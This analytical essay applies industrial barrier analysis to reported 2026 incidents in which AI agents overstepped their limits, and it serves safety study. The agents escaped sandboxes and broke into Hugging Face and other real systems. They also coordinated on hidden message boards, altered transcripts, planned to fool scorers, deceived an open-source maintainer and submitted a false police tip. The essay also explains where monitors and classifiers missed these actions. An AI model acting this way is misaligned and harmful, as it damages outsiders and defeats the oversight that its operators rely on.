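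Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." An agent can still follow that instruction if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" would become false.

Training can also go wrong in ways that the developer doesn't notice. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a practice website, but the site had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded it for completing the task. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs for the model that broke into Hugging Face.

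Anthropic tested the connection by training a model on 80 practice environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations, so the quality of training evidently matters a great deal, and it has to be maintained. When Anthropic paused to check its training environments in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

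### OpenAI's hundredfold result

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used tasks from ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises the agents had been working on, to build a test of how prone a model is to compromising infrastructure outside the scope of its task. OpenAI reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. Elsewhere in the report, it gives a similar figure for the harness and prompt of Codex, its coding agent. In preliminary experiments, the tendency could fall to less than 1% of what it was with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

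A hundredfold reduction is a very large effect for a change that takes so little effort. A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would credit the same reduction to a shutdown valve that fails one time in a hundred. The result suggests that models that behave recklessly under one set of instructions may behave far better under another, and that companies benefit from writing careful instructions.

The result can't show how much of the benefit came from the instructions, because the harness changed at the same time. It is also a ratio, so the remaining risk depends on the original rate. If half of all runs originally led to a compromise, a hundredfold reduction leaves one run in 200. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, so a single pass through them would still produce four or five compromises.

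The less reassuring reading is that the behaviour depends on a setting that somebody can leave out. In July, the models were running without the production prompts, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities. OpenAI says that research workloads often lack the production safeguards. The rule about relief valves from the previous section applies here, since the failure rate has to include the times when somebody has bypassed the barrier. If the prompt reduces the risk a hundredfold but is missing from one run in 20, the remaining risk is:

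0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

That is about a seventeenfold reduction instead of a hundredfold one. If the prompt is missing from one run in ten, the reduction is only about ninefold. At that point, including the prompt in every run would help more than improving its wording.

I would take both readings seriously, but they lead to different work.

If instructions help, a company should write them carefully and test them. The harness should not start an agent without them if people can leave them out.

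### What developers claim in their own risk reports

Anthropic's published risk reports show how much a developer relies on each kind of argument. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic made three main claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, that it could not reliably cover its tracks on them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across interactions. Together with some incomplete monitoring, these claims supported the conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic expected that models might be able to subvert many of its tests and safeguards in the fairly near future.

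The eight claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, no longer include general unreliability. The inability argument is now the narrower claim that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Most of the other claims concern behaviour. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up across many settings and that Anthropic has failed to detect. If that claim is wrong, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that other measures would prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore depends heavily on the models being as well behaved as they appear.

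The report lists several ways it could be mistaken. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The second possibility would especially weaken an argument that a model is trustworthy, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The August report also reflects a loss of confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It cites the August report and attributes the change to uncertainty after the recent incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the rating was still "low" for the 5.2 models in November. He tentatively agrees with it but thinks that such judgements ultimately come down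 to "vibes".

Outside review is still limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can find errors in its reasoning, but they have to take its test results on trust.

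### Whether to credit good behaviour

The best argument for counting trained behaviour as a barrier is that it goes wherever the agent goes. A model that avoids harming people might stop on a path that nobody thought to block with a sandbox or a restricted account. Anthropic's instructions to the agent in the Philadelphia case did not forbid it to submit forms, but a better-behaved model could have recognised that the police should not receive a false murder tip. Anthropic evidently expects this restraint from its models when containment fails, since it blamed the summer's incidents on the models' reasoning and recklessness as well as on poor operational security.

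The record so far doesn't support much credit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That failure rate is about twice the maximum allowed for any credit in a LOPA. The rate per temptation may be higher, since some of the other 34 runs may never have given the model a reason to overstep. However, these were hacking exercises, and an agent that tidies customer records may behave better.

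Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found misbehaviour in simulations of less obviously adversarial work. Leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These are case studies in invented situations, so they show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs, a company needs about 3,000 test runs without a failure, and the runs have to resemble real use. Clymer and colleagues compare the problem to a brake cable that never snaps in testing but eventually snaps in one of the many cars sold. Carmakers therefore add a second brake system. Similarly, a company can set up its agents so that several models would have to misbehave together to cause harm, although models can share weaknesses.

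Good behaviour also tends to fail under particular conditions, which an average can hide. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An agent with an impossible job is more likely to look for a way around its limits, and a missing file or a broken login can make an ordinary job impossible.

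A reasonable compromise is to count trained behaviour in the estimate of how often a scenario starts. If an agent with its usual prompt tries to delete live records once in 10,000 jobs, that figure already includes the benefit of its training and instructions. Crediting them again as a protection layer would count that benefit twice. SINTEF's definition supports this approach, since training and instructions would be control measures under it rather than barriers. If the scenario starts with somebody else's mistake, such as leaving a network connection open, the agent's restraint could be credited separately, but only if its measured failure rate in that situation is 10% or less.

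The customer-database company should still add its system prompt to the inventory. The entry would list the prompt's function as "discourage deletion" and its owner as whoever is allowed to edit the text. The last test should be a set of trial runs with the current model, including some in which the assigned task is impossible. The prompt would disappear if somebody started the agent from a script that doesn't load it.

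## What held and what failed when agents crossed their limits in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, agents in several tests went beyond what their operators had authorised and acted on other people's systems. In the best-documented case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has published a timeline, with most events timed to the minute, so readers can follow the incident one barrier at a time.

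### The containment OpenAI had planned

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, an isolated workspace on a shared computer, and controlled the container's network access separately. Agents often need to install software packages, which people normally download from the internet. OpenAI didn't want to give the agents that connection, so it hosted Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, to supply the packages. Artifactory could reach outside addresses that the agents could not.

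OpenAI had clearly designed this arrangement to block internet access. It also relied on it to keep agents apart, though much less of the design served that purpose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the agents as "meant to be fully isolated from one another". But as METR understands it, Artifactory's makers did not explicitly design it to separate its users' activity. Many of OpenAI's agents also shared one login. They stayed apart partly because no agent had yet thought of leaving a note for another, which is an accidental barrier.

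### Two months of warnings

On May 8, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which the network block kept it from opening. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the disallowed internet access around then, but the activity continued.

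On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises, and realised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the wider network. The staff on call then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

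On June 27, the detection worked and the responders understood what was happening, but they made the wrong decision. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A port sweep may not have looked alarming in an exercise where models are supposed to practise hacking. For the most severe alerts from its new monitors, OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

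The agents kept their administrator rights for another week. Late on July 4, their traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. The outage set off an alert on July 5, and while restoring the service, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. The outage led to the investigation that the June 27 alert should have started, but nobody had planned it as a safeguard. If OpenAI had given Artifactory more capacity, the same traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

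### Why the July 5 response was not enough

OpenAI's responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage for study and revoked the agents' credentials. By early July 6, they had a rebuilt version running. They had blocked the vulnerable routes, removed the shared login from new jobs and restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7.

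The repairs worked against the flaws the responders knew about. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed. But early on July 8, 35 hours later, agents were on the internet again, having used a different flaw in Artifactory that nobody at OpenAI or JFrog had known about.

The responders can't fairly be blamed for missing an unknown flaw, but their plan for blocking internet access still relied on Artifactory having no others. Agents could still reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could still reach outside addresses, so the same path to the harm remained, with some of its known openings closed. On July 20, OpenAI removed that path by taking Artifactory out of this research environment and, at first, denying all outbound connections.

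The responders also left in place the agents' reasons for looking for a way out. ExploitGym still contained tasks that no model had ever solved, and the internal research model had been trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand its significance. A new board appeared on July 8. METR notes that posting to it required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so removing the shared login couldn't prevent it.

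### From July 8 to July 20

Late on July 9, an agent gained control of the virtual machine that enclosed its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, as designed, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

On the same day, other agents replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's storage with one they controlled. If one of OpenAI's test machines had then started or restarted and requested the trusted image, it could have run the agents' software automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded the replacement, but that was luck, since nobody had taken steps to keep the machines from requesting the image.

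Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of running code on one server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Some internal limits held. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider cluster data and stored secrets. Other agents got administrator access by other routes.

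One event is impossible to classify because OpenAI doesn't identify who stopped it. On July 13, agents modified a private Hugging Face code repository and opened a draft request to merge a change. The change never reached production because someone closed the request and deleted the branch. A designed barrier worked if a Hugging Face engineer rejected the change, but no barrier was involved if an agent closed its own request.

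It is also unclear what ended the attack. METR found that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs terminated on July 12, but it does not know why so many stopped at once. They may have hit a time limit. OpenAI can't have stopped them in response, because it didn't link the attack on Hugging Face to its agents until July 20.

Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. The activity seemed unrelated, but while investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, which helped the companies realise that they were probably investigating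 the same incident.

Hugging Face had designed its detection to catch intruders, but for OpenAI it was accidental protection. OpenAI did not maintain or test it, and the agents could have picked a target that monitored its systems less carefully.

The July 19 alert worked better than the one in June because people acted on it, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

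| Date | Barrier or circumstance | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Network isolation | Designed by OpenAI | Held: the agent could not reach the internet |
| May 26 | Network isolation | Designed by OpenAI | Failed: agents got out through Artifactory |
| June 27 | Monitoring alert | Designed by OpenAI | Gave a correct warning, but staff let the run continue |
| July 4 | Outage caused by agents' traffic | Accidental | Led to an investigation |
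| July 6–8 | Repairs to Artifactory | Designed by OpenAI | Held against three attempts, then failed against an unknown flaw |
| July 9 | Block on direct connections | Designed by OpenAI | Held, but the agent went round it |
| From July 9 | No machine requesting the substituted image | Accidental | Apparently held |
| July 11–13 | Limits on a server's credentials | Designed by Hugging Face | Held against one agent; others gained administrator access elsewhere |
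| July 12 | End of many agents' runs | Unknown | The attack wound down |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face's detection of the intrusion | Designed by Hugging Face, accidental for OpenAI | Worked, but only after the intrusion |
| July 19 | Monitoring alert | Designed by OpenAI | Worked, but agents went further before the runs stopped |

Comparing the number of rows that held with the number that failed would be a mistake, because a refusal that stopped one agent did little to contain the group. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack. If 700 agents try a barrier that stops 99 out of every 100, about seven get through. In July one was often enough, because agents shared credentials and working methods on the board.

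### A check that did not exist

One of the strongest influences on the agents was a safeguard that OpenAI had never built. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it broke into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the work. METR believes they could have submitted it and passed.

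The agents didn't submit improperly obtained flags, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject them. Many of them then worked on ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. So the imagined check discouraged a fairly harmless form of cheating and gave the agents a reason to attempt a much more harmful one.

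A real check could have had the same effect. This is another reason to record what else happens when a barrier works, as Leveson's objection to the bowtie suggested. If an agent is likely to keep trying after a refusal, the company needs to know what it would do next.

### Who has checked this account

METR and Redwood studied what the agents did, how they collaborated and how they reasoned, not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remediation, the earlier incidents in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They did not try to confirm OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen before publishing their own. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but the table's judgements about which of OpenAI's barriers held still rest mainly on OpenAI's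 own account.

METR and OpenAI give accounts of record tampering that are hard to reconcile. METR found that agents had developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and had used it successfully, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two organizations may be describing different records. A company that relies on an offline monitor should find out whether its own agents can alter the monitor's input.

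### The UK institute's permissive tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had removed some barriers on purpose in its tests of Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

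These 10 failures were connected. Most of the actions came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which left public messages offering to work with other agents and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these accounts. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 may therefore overstate how often an agent would start acting this way without help from an earlier one.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. Reviewing strangers' code is a designed barrier for an open-source project, but AISI had no control over how well this maintainer did it. AISI acknowledges that the margin was sometimes narrow and rested on "human vigilance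 rather than a technical barrier".

AISI's own detection also depended partly on chance. The agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get past some of GitHub's restrictions. Data leaving through Tor set off AISI's general security monitoring on July 28, three days after the unauthorised behaviour began. Without those restrictions, the agent might not have needed Tor, and the alert might have come later or not at all. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran, but staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

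AISI lists its sandbox among the things that limited the damage, since no agent reached the institute's other internal systems, but no agent tried to reach them. The sandbox may be excellent, but these runs didn't test it, so its "last test" entry in an inventory should not change.

AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit their use of the internet, because, it says, models with alignment training hadn't clearly needed such instructions. So it had relied on good behaviour as a barrier without testing it in the conditions of the exercise. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits, but AISI found that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed.

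### The false tip and Anthropic's October report

The false murder tip in Philadelphia came from a small model doing a much more ordinary job than hacking. It also shows that a missing barrier can go unnoticed for a long time when no harm results. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the July 18 tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. Detectives could have acted on the tip during that time.

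Accounts differ on what kept the tip from the detectives. According to the police statement reported by Fortune, the submission itself was marked as spam. Novaknown reports that the tip went into police records but the notification email went to spam. The police statement is the better source, but the difference matters. If only the email went to spam, any investigator who looked through the website's records could have found the tip and believed it, and a change to the email settings would have removed the protection.

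The tip might also have failed because it was poorly made up. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude claimed to remember someone "matching the description", but the website gave no description of the killer. A careful detective might have noticed this, but no detective read the tip. A more capable model would probably not make the same mistake.

Anthropic disclosed the tip in its October 9 report, in a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites. Besides the fees and URL shorteners mentioned earlier, the report covers cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or reached data behind an access token. The token was a designed barrier, because site owners use access tokens to keep out people without permission. The Philadelphia form had no comparable barrier, since it was open to everyone and Anthropic's instructions had not ruled out submitting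 it.

Fortune describes another case in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. The barrier seems to have failed rather than been missing. A company can quickly add a missing rule, but repeating a rule that the agent has already broken may not help, and the harness may have to block the submission.

Anthropic chose a stronger measure than either, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

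### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

These cases are all disclosed failures. Nobody publishes an incident report when a sandbox refuses a connection and the agent gives up, so we can't infer from these cases how often sandboxes work. They also leave out anything the companies haven't found. The Philadelphia tip sat in Anthropic's logs for ten weeks, and AISI is auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. AISI's report is the only one of the three that gives a clear total number of runs from which to calculate a failure rate, but those runs influenced one another.

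Most of the cases also come from tests with some safeguards removed, including the OpenAI and AISI evaluations and the four earlier incidents Anthropic describes, in which Claude models broke into real systems. OpenAI has since replayed some of the July runs through a production safeguard and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. An office agent with its normal prompt and classifiers would probably overstep less often than these agents did.

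But an office agent may also have fewer protections around it. OpenAI had isolated containers, outbound network controls and a security team on call, while many companies give an agent a laptop and a set of passwords. The removed safeguards mostly affect how often an agent tries to cross a boundary, so a company can't use their absence to judge whether its own boundary would hold.

The accidental barriers are harder still to judge, because most of them faced only one known challenge.

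## How can you tell whether a stop would happen again?

If a company has saved the record of an AI agent's run, it can restart the agent many times from just before it stopped and count how often it stops again. This is called resampling, and it suits cases where the agent itself broke off. Nobody can rerun the Buncefield explosion in this way to see how often so few people get hurt. To test a safeguard, the company can use replay, which means running the safeguard over the record of an incident it wasn't guarding and checking whether it would have been triggered.

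Anthropic used both tests in September 2026 to study the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations.

### How the four incidents ended

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of secret text. The prompts said there was no internet access, but there was.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session timed out while the agent was preparing another. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the attack ended when the company's server stopped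 responding. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target and later broke into an outsider's machine. It stopped when it used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

A time limit, an unresponsive server and a usage limit ended three of the four incidents. As far as the published account shows, nobody intended any of them to protect outsiders from an agent.

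The remaining incident looked better. An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet, tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model then broke into a neighbouring system. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped attacking it.

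Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described stopping unprompted as the behaviour the company most wanted to see. It listed this stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism", but warned that three isolated incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

### Running the moment again

A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same record can lead to different actions. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that a single run is a poor basis for explaining what a model did. In simulated scenarios where models blackmail someone, they restarted each run 100 times from every sentence of the model's reasoning. Some sentences gave an apparent motive, that the model's survival came first, but the models chose blackmail about as often without those sentences or anything similar.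 An agent's stated reason for stopping also needs to be tested with repeated runs.

Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised the company, and let each rerun continue for up to 10 actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. Anthropic wrote that the original stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

Anthropic doesn't state how many reruns that percentage is based on. If there were 200, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 10%, which would not change the conclusion.

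The 5.5% includes only stops within the next 10 actions, and the model might have stopped later. If the chance of stopping were 5.5% in every further 10 actions, half of the runs would stop within about 120 actions and nine in ten within about 410. But a model that has just reasoned its way to continuing may do the same next time, and could go on indefinitely. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth. Even 120 actions can do a lot of damage. Opus 4.7 took fewer than 100 to go from finding the real company to deleting one of its user accounts.

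Anthropic changed the record and ran it again to find out what had caused the stop. The model never stopped when a fictitious company name replaced the real one, and it always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. So recognising a real target stopped this model, but the model seldom recognised one by itself. In the terms Sklet uses for barriers, the recognition was highly effective but very unreliable.

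Other models were also tested from the same point in the record. Claude Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of reruns, Mythos 5 in under 1%, and six others never did. The comparison is rough because these models were continuing a record that another model had written, but it gives little reason to think a newer model would reliably have stopped there.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating what models do, describes a related technique, which is to vary the strength of the suspected cause instead of removing it. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a small change to a software project, but an automatic check blocked the change because of errors already in the code. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, it bypassed the check less often, which suggests that it was avoiding the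 work. Similarly, if an agent gave up on a locked database, a company could make the lock progressively easier to get past and see at what point the agent goes through.

### Trying out barriers that were not there

Reruns can also show whether a new measure would have helped. Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions to say that the model could end the task with a command, without penalty, if the environment had failed. The model then gave up within four turns in every rerun that started when its target went down, but it gave up within 10 turns in only 40% of reruns that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real.

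The early version of Opus 4.6 already had such a command and tried to use it, but a mistake in Anthropic's harness kept it from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. An exit command is a designed barrier against this sort of incident. A single trial before the evaluation would have shown it was broken.

A reminder of an agent's limits works best when the agent has just read it. The researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when this message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Without the message, it never stopped. If a company states an agent's limits only once, at the start of a job that runs for a thousand actions, the statement may have lost most of its effect by the time it's needed. It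 would be safer for the harness to repeat the limits just before any risky step.

Opus 4.7 acted against the real company much less often when it was told that access was not permitted. With the unmodified record, it did so in about 69% of reruns. Adding a domain record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reading rather than changing anything. A message from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

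### Replaying the safeguards

Anthropic later ran several safeguards, none of them active during the evaluations, over the records of the first three incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked, with over 40% of turns flagged | Blocked, with over 40% of turns flagged | Blocked, with over 40% of turns flagged |
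| Auto-mode classifier | Blocked, with 66% of actions denied | Blocked, with 55% of actions denied | Mostly failed, with 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor | Missed, with about 1% of actions flagged | Caught, with about 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Caught, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

Anthropic says that its new live blocking monitors, which check for escape attempts, "reliably" catch the behaviours in these incidents, but it gives no figures. It built the monitors in August in response to the same incidents it later replayed to test them, so a failure would have been surprising. The result shows that the monitors work as intended, but it is much weaker evidence that they would catch an escape that looks different.

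The cyber classifiers, which keep customers from using Claude for hacking, also have a perfect record in the replay, but they would have blocked the exercise itself. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack. Anthropic therefore scored the agents' actions without the instructions, and the classifiers still flagged many turns before the agents had reached the internet. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, so evaluators switch these classifiers off for hacking tests. A safeguard that has to be off during an activity can't count as a barrier for that activity, even if it does well in a replay.

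To judge whether the auto-mode classifier would stop an attack again, you need to know both how often it denies actions and what the agent does after a denial. Anthropic partly tested the second by restarting the agents from the moment of a denial. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to gathering information. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the classifier usually denied as well. The internal research model rarely tried to continue the attack after a denial, but denials were rare. Anthropic suggests this was because the model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block.

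The offline monitor reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly included the claim that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated the claim as true and flagged almost nothing. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning would not have helped with the internal research model. The monitor flagged nothing in the actions or results, and caught the incident only because the model eventually noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. But the reruns suggest that the model noticing the harm was unusual. If so, the stop and the detection were not separate protections, because both depended on it, and in most other versions of the run the agent would have continued and the monitor would have missed it. A company could run its monitor twice,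 once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate a run if either pass flags it, though this would produce more false alarms.

OpenAI did a similar replay for the Hugging Face break-in. Its Codex agent has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks any action that needs elevated permissions and can block it or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. That is encouraging, particularly if one flag is enough to stop a run, but OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how it chose them. Because the agents shared their methods, one run that got through could also have helped many others. And since the reviewer checks only actions that need elevated permissions, it might have missed the notes that agents left for each other with ordinary permissions.

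### Where the tests fall short

A replay treats the record as fixed, but a safeguard that had been present would have changed what came next. For example, if the 7% figure for auto mode covers the internal research model's whole run of about 1,300 actions, it implies about 90 denials, far more than the 20 at which a person takes over. But the agent would have taken a different path after the first denial, and nobody knows how many more denials would have followed. A replay can directly show only the first intervention, and finding out what would happen after that requires reruns.

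Designers' prior knowledge of an incident is harder to correct for. If they have read about it, they will build a safeguard that catches it, often without trying to. The remedy is to replay incidents that were withheld from them, or incidents from another company.

To repeat a run, a company needs at least the full message history and snapshots of the agent's files, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Even with both, it can't restore outside services to their earlier state. PyPI no longer has the malicious package, and the company that Opus 4.7 attacked has presumably changed its passwords. Anthropic therefore had a Claude model simulate the outside systems' responses, and acknowledges that these may not match the real ones.

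Editing the record can also have unintended effects. When Anthropic inserted a neutral opening that said nothing about whether the target was real into the internal research model's reasoning, the rate of standing down rose from 5.5% to 14%. Some of the effect of any insertion may therefore come from the interruption. Macar and colleagues found the opposite problem in their blackmail scenarios, where handwritten sentences had little effect on the outcome and similar sentences the model had produced itself had much more. Anybody using this method should include a neutral edit for comparison and trust the difference between two conditions more than either percentage.

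A rerun also starts after the agent has already begun to misbehave, so it can't show how often an agent would get into that position. To measure this, Anthropic built simulated exercises that agents had to do from the beginning and couldn't solve within the permitted scope. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82%. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. A second set of exercises involved ordinary coding and data work that the agents could finish only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

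These rates are probably too high for a real deployment, because the program running the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour. They may also be wrong because the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

### How many reruns a claim needs

A set of clean reruns, like a long accident-free record, limits how common failures can be but doesn't prove that they are impossible.

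If an agent fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n.

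| Reruns without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The first two rows use the exact formula, since the approximation is poor for small n.)

In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a barrier earns credit only if it fails at most 10% of the time, and showing that takes at least about 30 reruns without a failure. The next level of credit, at most one failure in a hundred, takes 300. If one rerun fails, the number needed for that level rises to about 475.

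The first row applies when people are reassured by one good outcome. One clean stop is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. For the internal research model, the measured failure rate over the next 10 actions was 94.5%.

The rule also applies to Anthropic's zeros. When the operator's message forbade access, Opus 4.7 never touched the real company. Anthropic doesn't give the number of reruns, but the percentages published for the other versions of that experiment all fit 48 each. If this version also had 48, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. That would be low enough for the lowest level of LOPA credit, but only at that moment in that run.

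The 3/n rule assumes independent runs, but reruns from one point share everything that came before it. Three hundred reruns from one moment can establish what the agent does at that moment, but they may be little help in predicting the next incident. Anthropic makes the same observation about one of its charts, where drawing more samples from the same actions would hardly improve the precision because the samples are highly correlated.

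Spreading the reruns over many different moments is better, but reruns from the same moment may still be correlated, which reduces how much they add. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reruns from each moment and ρ is the correlation between those reruns. With 30 reruns from each of 10 moments and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 reruns are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, so the upper bound is roughly 16% instead of 1%.

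Suppose the customer-database agent from the earlier sections finds the old script with the administrator token, doesn't use the token, and asks an engineer for help. The company could restart it 30 times from the moment it opened the script, with the token giving access only to a disposable copy of the database. If the agent used the token even once, the company would know that the request for help was partly luck, and could delete the token. If it never did, the company might still reasonably delete the token first, but it should then repeat the test with other credentials in other places before relying on the agent's restraint.

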